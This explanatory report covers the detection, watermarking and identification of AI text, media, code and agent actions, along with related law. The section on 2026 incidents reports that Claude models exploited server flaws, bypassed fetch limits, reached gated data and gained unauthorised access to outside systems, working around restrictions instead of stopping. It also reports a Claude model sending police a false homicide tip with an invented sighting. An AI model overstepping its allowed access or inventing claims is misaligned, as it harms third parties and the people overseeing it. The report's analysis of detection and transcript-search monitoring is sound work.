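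People are less reliable than the best of these systems. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners correctly identified 71% of fake recordings and 64% of real ones. Five years earlier, listeners had recognised 73% of the real ones. They had become more suspicious of real speech and had not improved at spotting fakes.

Detectors do worst on video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) compared 271 real clips of people speaking with 2,420 AI versions from seven recent generators. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound. The best of nine detectors had an AUROC of 0.70, and several were close to 0.5. People recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips.

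All nine detectors were trained on an older dataset of altered faces. When the researchers retrained the best one on a single newer generator, its AUROC rose to at least 0.93 for three commercial generators but hardly changed for a fourth. Retraining on two other generators helped little or lowered the average. On this evidence, none of these open detectors is reliable enough to justify removing a video, though a commercial system trained on recent generators might do better.

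### Whether visual media are easier to detect

The table shows the best result from several of these tests.

| Content | Test | AI content caught | Human or real content wrongly flagged | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, about 750 words | Desai and colleagues | 97% | None of 9,687 (Pangram 4.1) | Mostly public datasets |
| Text imitating an author, about 500 words | Epoch AI | 90% | None of 495 | One method of disguise |
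| Images | Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.6% | No commercial detectors |
| Audio, commercial detectors | Podonos | Almost 100% | 0.1% | The same clips in every release |
| Audio, open detectors | Sharma and Wang | 71% | 29% | Clips of four seconds or less |
| Video | Shykula and colleagues | AUROC of 0.70 | AUROC of 0.70 | Detectors trained on old fakes |

These tests don't allow a strict comparison. The researchers generated most of the AI text themselves, whereas the images had already circulated online and included small edits to real photographs. The text results come from the best commercial products, while the image and video results come from open detectors and general-purpose models. A fair test would use recent material from real disputes in every modality and compare detectors at the same false positive rate.

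Even so, the results don't support the idea that images and video are easier to detect than text. An undisguised AI article is probably easier to recognise today than a realistic AI photograph. Detection is harder when text is very short, edited or deliberately disguised, and when only one corner of a photograph has been altered.

Visual media are still easier to mark than text, but *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) notes that such marks cover only generators whose makers cooperate. The second premise, that text is harder to verify, therefore holds better for watermarks than for detectors. It is weakest for long, undisguised text when the only question is whether an AI wrote it.

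### One million comments

Suppose a news site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which AI wrote 20,000 (2%) and people wrote 980,000. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 19,000 of the AI comments and wrongly flag 9,800 of the human ones.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
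| 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 19,000 | 98 | 99.5% |

The table keeps the true positive rate at 95% to isolate the effect of false alarms. In practice, a detector with a stricter threshold usually misses more AI comments.

At a false positive rate of 1%, humans wrote a third of the flagged comments, so the site shouldn't delete flagged comments automatically. It could still estimate what share of its comments is AI-written. The detector flags 2.88% of all comments. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate gives (2.88 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 2%. The estimate is correct even though many individual flags are wrong, if the site knows both rates for its own comments.

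At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the site could send flagged comments to moderators or ask the posters to confirm that they wrote them. Automatic bans would still wrongly punish up to 980 people. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI comments are. If only 0.2% of the comments were AI-written, the detector would flag 1,900 correctly and 998 wrongly, so about a third of the flags would again be wrong.

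The bottom row matches Pangram's result on web pages, where it flagged two of 20,100 pages. But comments are often much shorter than web pages, and Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words. The top row is therefore more realistic for comments like the one about the reservoir.

False positives also add up when a detector checks several texts by the same person. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates per essay for essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates per applicant, since each applicant submits several. If the rate is 1% per essay and the errors are independent, an applicant who wrote five essays without AI has a 4.9% chance of being flagged at least once.

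An admissions office that rejected anyone with a single flagged essay would therefore turn away about one honest applicant in twenty. If it required two flags out of five, it would turn away about one in a thousand. But errors on one writer's essays are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual style that causes one false flag may cause one in every essay. The office would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the work, before accusing anyone.

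## Why AI-written code is hard to trace

The script that reposts the reservoir comment has to run, so its writer has few choices. In Python, a common programming language, the first line of a loop must end in a colon, and the lines inside the loop need an indent. A command from a software library works only under its exact name. If the writer names the list of accounts "accounts", every later reference to that list must use the same name, whereas an essayist could switch to "profiles".

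The writer can still choose the names of variables (labels for stored values), the wording of explanatory notes, and the order of steps that don't depend on each other. In *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, Yu, Liu and Li (2026) found that entropy in a small coding model was consistently higher for names and values than for keywords, operators and punctuation.

If a function (a self-contained block of code that does one job) has 300 tokens, of which 20% are free, its expected watermark score is 0.8 × 0.2 × √300, or about 2.8, well short of the threshold of 4. This uses the simplified model applied earlier to prose, with half the vocabulary green and free tokens green 90% of the time. Many functions are far shorter. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that human solutions to three standard sets of programming problems average 57 tokens, which would give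 a score of about 1.2.

A stronger watermark doesn't solve the problem. Even if every free token in the 300-token function were green, the score would be only about 3.5. Raising it further would mean changing tokens that the program needs.

### Marking only the free tokens

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model had written "return" and was about to write "sum", the correct word. The green list happened to include "mean" but not "sum", so the watermarked model wrote "mean" and the program failed.

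Their method, SWEET, avoids most such errors by calculating the entropy at each step and applying the green list only where entropy is high. The detector also ignores the low-entropy tokens. In the 300-token function, it would count only the 60 free tokens. About 54 of them would be green, compared with 30 by chance, and the score would rise from 2.8 to 6.2.

Real code doesn't divide so neatly into free and forced tokens, and the detector has to run a language model over the code to estimate which are which. The detector usually doesn't have the user's prompt, although Lee and colleagues found that SWEET still worked without it. They tested SWEET and the ordinary green list with StarCoder, an open coding model, and tuned each watermark to detect as much AI code as possible while losing about a tenth of the model's correct answers. The false positive rate was just under 5%.

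| Set of problems | Correct with no watermark | Green list: correct | Green list: AI code caught | SWEET: correct | SWEET: AI code caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 23.7% | 38% |

The SWEET watermark caught at least twice as much AI code as the green list watermark, but it still missed most of the AI code on the DS-1000 benchmark. When the researchers strengthened the watermarks on DS-1000 until the AUROC passed 0.9, the share of correct programs fell to 18.8% with SWEET and 8.6% with the green list. A false positive rate of 5% is also too high for most uses.

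Later comparisons are less favourable to SWEET. *PromptMark* (2026) reports that SWEET significantly reduced code correctness. Yu and colleagues scored seven watermarks by their average detection performance across a range of correctness levels, and the plain green list beat SWEET in seven of twelve Python tests.

Their own method performed best. It uses the programming language's grammar to avoid promoting tokens that would make the code invalid, and it favours green tokens more strongly among names than among keywords. It scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the Python tests, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 for SynthID-Text, which Google and Anthropic use for prose.

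All these experiments used small open models, which solve far fewer problems than current commercial ones, so the loss of correctness in a commercial coding assistant could be quite different. A company could run each watermarked program and generate another if it fails. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) calls this cumbersome and notes that it works only if tests for the program already exist.

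### Marks added after the code is written

A company can let the model finish a working program and then make small changes that don't affect what the program does, instead of influencing the model's choices as it writes. In an example from *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026), the variable "num_val" becomes "NumVal" and the test "num_val <= 1" becomes "1 >= NumVal". Each choice encodes part of an identifier for the AI model, and the watermarking software repeats the identifier across the file so that it can survive some edits.

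The identifier has 24 bits, enough for almost 17 million models or versions. In 1,750 Python files, the detector recovered it every time from unedited code and raised no false alarms. Renaming eight variables only lowered the recovery rate to 97.6%. But a file needs at least 32 places where a change is possible. The short function in the example has about four, and the reservoir script might well have too few.

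This kind of mark can also conflict with a project's style. Python programmers usually write variable names in lower case, so a reviewer might ask for "NumVal" to be changed back without knowing it was part of a watermark. *PromptMark*, which also hides its signal in names, found that strict rules for choosing them produced unnatural names and made the code harder to read.

Software teams routinely reformat code, rename variables and reorganise code without changing what it does. Yu and colleagues tried seven edits that kept the program's behaviour the same, and their method's score fell from 0.87 to between 0.70 and 0.84. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that removing the explanatory notes alone considerably weakened the SWEET watermark. These notes are ordinary prose, so they provide much of the freedom in wording that a watermark needs.

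A complete rewrite by another AI does more damage. Choi and colleagues argue that no watermark based on the form of the code can survive it, because the second model makes all the choices about form again. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark trained to withstand such rewriting. More than 99.7% of working programs still worked after marking, but the AUROC averaged only 0.74 after five AI models had rewritten the code. In one test, the detector caught 46% of the rewritten programs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked ones. The watermark holds only four bits, so unmarked code has roughly a one in sixteen chance of matching by accident.

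Watermarking is still improving. *SynMark* (2026) reports gains in correctness and robustness over the earlier watermarks it tested. But Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no watermark in use could reliably attribute code to the model that produced it.

### Detectors for code

Detectors that work well on prose do badly on code. Lee and colleagues tested six detectors, including GPTZero, on code and got AUROC scores from 0.43 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven text detectors, which also performed poorly. The same constraints make both human and AI code predictable, so predictability is weak evidence that an AI wrote a piece of code.

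Classifiers trained on code do better, but mainly on code that resembles their training data. *AICD Bench* (2026) contains two million samples from 77 AI models in nine programming languages. Current detectors struggled with unfamiliar languages, models and types of software, and did particularly badly on disguised code and code that mixed human and AI work. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) notes that detectors often learn the quirks of particular models and that even minor edits can reduce their accuracy.

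Many programmers now mix AI-written code with their own. A programmer may accept three lines from an AI assistant, change one of them and write the next ten alone. In *HybridCodeAuthorship*, Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) imitated this by having AI models replace parts of 4,196 human-written Python files. They then tested how well two detectors could identify the AI lines. The better one scored at most 0.56 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of AI lines that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

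The other detector flagged 99% of the substantive lines one model wrote, but only 27% of all the lines it flagged were AI-written. A manager who used it to find AI code for extra review would review most of the file.

### Estimating how much code AI writes

A detector that is too inaccurate to judge one file can still give a good estimate for a large collection. Daniotti et al. (2026), writing in *Science*, used one to estimate the AI-written share of Python code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They trained it on pairs of functions that did much the same job, one written by a human and the other by AI. The human functions were mainly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To create the AI versions, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description.

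The classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on functions it hadn't seen. The researchers applied it to 5 million functions that about 160,000 developers in six countries contributed between 2019 and 2024. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, puts the US share at about 5% in 2022. It lists shares for the other countries at the end of 2024 as 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China.

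These figures are the share of functions that the classifier flagged, corrected for both error rates. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) made this correction in *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the study, using the same calculation as in the example of a million comments.

Suppose the classifier's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, which would be consistent with an AUROC of 0.96. If AI wrote 290 of 1,000 functions, the classifier would correctly flag 261 of them and wrongly flag 71 of the 710 human-written ones, for a flagged share of 33.2%. Correcting for the error rates would recover the true share of 29%, but about a fifth of the flagged functions would still be human-written. An employer therefore couldn't fairly use a flag from this classifier to accuse a programmer of secretly using AI.

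The estimate depends on the error rates assumed for the classifier. If the classifier caught 70% of AI functions and the researchers assumed 90%, they would estimate a share of 22% instead of 29%. Daniotti et al. found that accuracy was somewhat lower on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations, though retraining helped with the newer models. In one simple check of the correction, the estimated US share for 2020, before these tools were widely available, was about zero, as expected.

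The study covers only public Python projects, and its data end in 2024. One of the researchers, Frank Neffke, expected the economic impact of AI coding to have grown since then.

### Whether origin is the right thing to check

The argument for ignoring where code came from is that reviewers can judge it by what it does. A flaw that lets an attacker read customers' passwords is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote it. Reviewers can read code, run it on a test machine and scan it for known weaknesses, even if it came from an open-weight model and carries no watermark. For example, the reservoir script's behavior is reason enough to block it.

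Testing, however, covers only the situations someone thought to test, and a deliberately hidden flaw may appear only under rare conditions. If a team knows that an AI wrote a complicated function and that no one on the team fully understands it, they have good reason to examine it more closely. But whether a competent person has reviewed the code matters most here, and a watermark can't show that.

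Choi and colleagues argue that if AI-written code turns out to be vulnerable, investigators need to know which model and version produced it, so they can notify the company and check other software. A popular model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects, whereas people's mistakes tend to vary. If investigators can describe the mistake precisely, they can search all code for it without knowing what wrote it, so a record of origin is most useful when the mistake takes a different form each time.

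Choi and colleagues note that coding models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, which matters in licensing disputes. The direct way to find copying is to compare the new code with the original, and this works equally well on code written by people. Proof that AI wrote the new code would then help decide whether an AI company shares the liability.

Security software needs to recognise malware's harmful behaviour, not its author. Investigators, however, may want to identify the AI system that wrote it, because that could lead them to a company with logs and a customer's account. A watermark might help them catch a careless criminal, but a more careful one could avoid it by using an open-weight model.

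In all these cases, knowing only that an AI wrote the code is of little use, because investigators need to identify the model, the version and often the customer. These are even harder to establish from the code. The origin of code is therefore hard to verify, but its behaviour is much easier to check and usually matters more when deciding whether to run it.

### What software projects check in practice

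Software developers already keep detailed records of where code comes from, but they designed most of them to prevent tampering, not to identify AI.

| Record | What it establishes | Does it reveal AI authorship? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | The holder of a particular cryptographic key signed a set of changes | Not normally |
| Build provenance | Which source code and build system produced a finished program | No |
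| Software bill of materials | Which components, and which versions of them, a program contains | No |
| Disclosure of AI help | What the contributor or coding tool reported | Yes, if the report is complete and honest |

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. A valid signature on a commit shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed. But a programmer can sign code that an AI wrote, and an AI agent with access to the programmer's key can sign as the programmer. The signature would identify an AI only if the agent had its own key and account.

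Build provenance covers the next stage, when a computer turns source code into a program that people can install. SLSA, a widely used framework for these records, has the build system produce a signed statement of what it built and from which source. These records can expose a program that doesn't match its public source code. In 2024, for example, an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, partly through a file that was in the released package but not in the public code repository. People could spot that mismatch without knowing whether an AI had helped write the file.

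A software bill of materials lists the components in a software product. When a component turns out to be dangerous, a company can search its lists for products that contain it. Some formats can also list AI models, but only those that are part of the product, such as a built-in chatbot, and not a coding assistant used to help write it.

Disclosure is the only one of these records intended to reveal AI authorship. Some coding tools disclose it automatically, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which by default adds a line to its commits naming Claude as a co-author, though users can turn this off or delete the line. Projects have different rules for human contributors. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, while the Linux kernel project accepts them and asks contributors to name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

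No detector is accurate enough to enforce either rule against someone who conceals their use of AI. When that happens, a project with a ban accepts code it meant to exclude. Under the kernel's approach, someone is still accountable for the code, because a person must sign off on every contribution and take responsibility for it, whether or not they mention the AI.

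## How an AI agent's actions can be identified and checked

When an AI agent presses "submit" on a web page, the browser sends the site a web request, a short message containing the address of a page or function, some technical details about the browser and often the contents of a form. A person, an ordinary script and an AI agent can all send the same request. An agent's request most closely resembles the user's when the agent works inside the user's own browser, because it then uses the same internet connection and logged-in accounts.

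Pressing a button also involves almost no choices that could carry a watermark. A website can look for indirect signs of an agent, such as a form filled in within half a second, but a person using a password manager can fill in a form that quickly too. In practice, a website can reliably identify an agent only if the agent's operator helps.

People who want to check an agent's action may be asking any of these questions:

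- Did an agent do this, or a person?
- Whose agent is it?
- Did anyone authorise it to do this?
- What did it do over the whole task?

Suppose the false story about the reservoir worries a resident called Maria, who asks an agent to buy one water filter for at most €60. The first shop is slow to confirm the order, so the agent buys the same filter from a second shop. Each shop receives an order for one filter at €49, and Maria pays €98.

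### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a project to let agents and other automated visitors prove where they come from. It belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method in a draft standard:

1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
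2. When the agent sends a request, its software signs the request with the private key and includes that web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address and uses it to check the signature.

If Maria's agent signs its requests, both shops can confirm that the requests came from someone who holds the company's key. Signing works even for a single click, while text watermarks need at least 200 tokens. Websites currently rely on internet addresses, which many customers of a cloud company may share, and on a label that each browser sends about itself, which anyone can copy.

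According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The simplest valid signature covers the name of the shop's website and the address of the key but not the order, so someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the form's contents, which would tie the signature to an order for one filter at €49, but the draft doesn't require this.

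Signing is optional, and most web requests carry no signature. The draft warns websites not to infer anything from a missing one. An unsigned order could come from a person, from an agent whose company hasn't adopted the system, or from someone hiding an agent. A dishonest operator can also abandon a web address with a bad reputation and set up another. The system is designed for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

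If a thief steals a company's private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its page, but websites may keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the public key expire. The draft includes no faster way to cancel a key.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) described an early version of the proposal that was meant only to provide information. By September 2026, a working group had taken it up as a proposed standard, with authors from Google and Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites. It is still a draft, and its details may change.

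### Identifiers for individual agents

Thousands of customers may use agents that share one company's key. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as its safety certifications. They compared this with aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of that type. They thought identifiers were most justified for systems that could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

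With such an identifier, a shop could report a problem with Maria's session to the agent's company, which could find the customer and stop the agent. The identifier would be more useful to a water authority that received an anonymous complaint, because the shop already knows Maria's name from the delivery address.

Anyone can copy a plain identifier, so a website needs a credential, a signed statement from an organisation it trusts. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold signed statements of an agent's identity and permissions. A credential proves only that the issuer vouched for these details, so the issuer has to check them before signing. The agent then has to present the credential, and the website has to accept the issuer.

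Identifiers also create a privacy risk. If Maria's agent used the same one on every website, the sites could combine their records to track her. Meunier and Major therefore advise companies to use keys that represent a company or a role rather than a person. A new identifier for each session would reduce tracking further, but the agent's company would need to keep a private record of which customer was behind each one.

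### Permission for a particular action

People already delegate access to their online accounts. When a calendar app asks to read someone's email, the email company shows the permissions the app wants. If the user agrees, the company gives the app a token, a digital pass limited to those permissions. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed extending it with signed credentials that link a user, an agent and the powers the user has given it.

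Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. The customer signs a "mandate" that approves a particular basket at a particular price or sets conditions for a later purchase. Maria's mandate could allow one water filter for up to €60. If the agent put two in one basket, the shop could see that the order exceeded the mandate and refuse it.

But Maria's agent bought the filters from different shops, and each order satisfied the conditions. A permission that limits each action separately doesn't necessarily limit the total. To catch the mistake, the shops or a payment company that handled both orders would have had to check whether the agent had already used the mandate.

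The mandate would be good evidence in a dispute because it records what Maria agreed to. It can't prove that the agent understood her request or chose a suitable filter. It also depends on Maria setting sensible limits and on someone other than the agent enforcing them.

### Activity logs

An activity log records, in order, the instruction an agent received, the pages it visited, the tools it used, and what it submitted and when. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring as ways to learn what agents are doing.

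The log of Maria's task would show one instruction, an order to the first shop, that shop's delay, and then an order to the second shop. Neither shop could reconstruct this sequence from its own records. Maria could use the log to ask the agent's company for a refund, and the company could use it to find other customers with the same problem.

A log is useful only if the company keeps it complete, protects it from later changes and has a person or program read it. It is also the most intrusive of these records, since it may contain everything the customer asked for and every page the agent opened. If Maria ran an open-weight model on her own computer, no AI company would have a log, so investigators would have to combine records from the shops, the payment company and her own machine.

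| Mechanism | Who has to cooperate | What it can establish about the purchase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The agent's company and the shop | A holder of the company's key signed the request | Which customer the agent was serving, and whether she agreed |
| Identifier with a credential | The agent's company, the issuer and the shop | Which session placed the order, and whom to contact about it | Whether the customer agreed to this order |
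| Delegated permission | Maria, the agent's company, and the shop or payment company | Maria approved one filter for up to €60 | Whether the agent had already bought one elsewhere |
| Activity log | The agent's company | One instruction led to two orders | Whether the log is complete, unless someone can check it against other records |

Signature checks don't have the statistical weaknesses of text watermarks and detectors. A shop that checks a signature correctly will almost never mistake an ordinary customer for a signed agent, regardless of the message's length. An agent's actions are therefore fairly easy to verify when its operator cooperates. Without that cooperation, they are hard to verify because the shop has little more than the request itself to go on.

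### When a website doesn't want the agent

Companies are less likely to identify their AI agents to a website if it may use that information to block them. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, alleging that Comet disguised the agent's visits as those of a person using Google's Chrome browser.

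Amazon argued that a shopping agent should identify itself and respect a shop's decision to admit or refuse it. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer and has the customer's permissions, so it doesn't need to identify itself separately. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers advertisements.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed, because the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month.

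Maria can authorise an agent to spend her money, but that doesn't oblige a shop to deal with it. Perplexity's position has some merit, since people don't normally tell a shop which software they use, and a large shop could use identification to exclude its rivals' agents. But a shop can't limit the damage from faulty agents, or offer agents a safer way to order, unless it can tell which visitors are agents.

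Few developers had published clear policies on how their agents identify themselves by the end of 2025. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven had published stable browser labels and IP addresses that a website could check. Six used browser labels resembling Chrome's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one they found that signed its requests cryptographically. Some developers may do more than they document, and these practices may have become more common since then.

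### What EU law requires agents to tell people

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI. This protects the people an agent deals with, not the websites it visits. In its non-binding Guidelines, the European Commission adds that an agent must disclose the person it is acting for, but the article itself doesn't mention this.

If Maria's agent emails the first shop about the missing confirmation and an employee answers, the agent's email should state that it comes from an AI agent acting for Maria. The agent probably has no duty to disclose this in a fully automatic checkout, because no person takes part.

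A signed web request wouldn't satisfy Article 50(1) because, under the Guidelines, a mark doesn't count if people can't perceive it at the time. Nor does a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. The exception for obvious AI applies only if an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI.

Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When they can't, they should design and instruct it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person, including someone representing an organisation. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when Maria authorises the payment. The Commission expects reminders where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them.

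The reservoir complaint is harder to classify. Direct interaction usually happens in real time or near it, and a clerk may not open the complaint for days. But the Guidelines also cover single messages and actions that prompt a person to respond. A cautious provider would therefore have the agent state in the form that it is an AI and name the person it is acting for. Article 50(1) wouldn't apply if a resident used AI to draft the complaint but checked and submitted it personally.

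The EU's marking rules exclude browser actions, but this duty extends EU coverage to many things that agents do. It is still difficult to enforce from outside. A clerk who receives a complaint with no disclosure can't tell whether a person wrote it or an agent's provider broke the rule.

### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore has no comparable legal duty, but its guidance covers more of what an agent does. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary guide for organisations that use agents. It recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can access, and requiring human approval before consequential steps such as payments.

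The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent that is responsible for it. If an agent sometimes acts independently and sometimes for a particular user, the organisation should record which role it had. This would help a company trace its own agents' actions, but it would help an outside shop only if the company shared the information.

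In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began similar work in early 2026. In a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, its cybersecurity centre asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and record who is responsible for their actions. The centre proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common technical standards.

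NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, and its concept paper is mainly about agents that organisations run on their own systems. An organisation can require its own agents to carry credentials and keep logs, but operators of public websites can't require this of visitors, so they rely more on systems such as Web Bot Auth.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested how well companies notice what their agents do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

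- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- reaching data that required payment or an access token;
- getting around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It informed each agency and briefed the White House. Fortune reported that in most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

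The false murder tip in Philadelphia was one of these cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

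Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic had a log of the submission from the start but hadn't yet examined it for this kind of action. If the agent had signed its request and the police website had checked the signature, the police could have contacted Anthropic the same day. A technical block on submitting forms would have prevented the tip.

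More serious incidents also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

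Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's work on a task. In August, it discovered that the search had missed a batch while it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then found a fourth case from January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Anthropic considers the October cases, including the false tip, significantly less severe. With this many transcripts, finding serious cases in the logs is itself a detection problem, and the result depends on what the search looks for.

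The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside evaluator, reported another case from a security exercise in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

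| Incident | Who found it | How | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases of unauthorised access | Anthropic | A search of about 141,000 transcripts | 30 July |
| Unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Its own security testing | 4 August |
| Unauthorised access in January | Anthropic | A search of transcripts that it had earlier missed | 9 September |
| False murder tip on 18 July | Anthropic | Its own test logs | 9 October |

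In each of these cases, whoever ran the test and held the full record discovered the incident. That is some evidence that logs are more useful than anything a website can see. But the table includes only incidents that a developer or evaluator found and disclosed, so it can't show how often agents do similar things for ordinary customers, or how often website owners notice first.

Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live web access for all internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

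### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

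Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such tests because it exempts research. One exemption covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission repeats the limit on real-world testing in its Guidelines on Article 50, and adds that the exemption for scientific research ends when a company also uses the system for other purposes.

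The lawyers' argument is strongest for the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic hadn't yet released the model and believed the test was a closed simulation. A court would have to decide whether a test becomes "real-world" when someone connects it to the internet by mistake. If the court goes by intention, a company could lose the exemption for a careful test on live websites but keep it for a careless one that reached the internet by accident. If the court goes by effects, the exemption would give little protection to any test that reaches a stranger's server.

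The argument is much weaker for the false tip, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and Anthropic had deliberately sent it to live web pages. But the EU's disclosure rule for agents wouldn't have applied anyway, since the tip went to a police force in the United States two weeks before Article 50 took effect.

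## Whether difficulty of verification explains the gaps in the rules

In 2024 California's legislature removed text from a bill on marking AI output, and a legislative committee gave technical difficulty as the reason. This is the clearest documentary evidence for the third premise, that rules cover some outputs less because they are harder to verify. But when the legislature revised the law in September 2026, it left text out again, even though Google had been watermarking text for more than two years and EU law required it by then. Difficulty helps explain why text gets weaker marks than images. It does much less to explain why some laws omit text altogether, and almost nothing to explain why they omit AI agents' actions.

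### How California's bill lost text

Senator Josh Becker introduced the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) as SB 942 on 17 January 2024. The first version contained only a statement of intent that consumers should be able to find out easily whether AI had created "images, audio, video, or text".

The California Legislature's draft of 20 March added duties for companies whose AI systems had more than a million monthly users. They would have to provide:

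- a public tool for checking whether their system had made a piece of text, an image, a video or a recording;
- a visible label on text, images and video;
- a hidden, machine-readable mark in images, audio and video.

The draft required a label on text but no hidden mark. It required a hidden mark in audio but didn't list audio among the media that needed a visible label. The drafters may already have been choosing a workable method for each medium.

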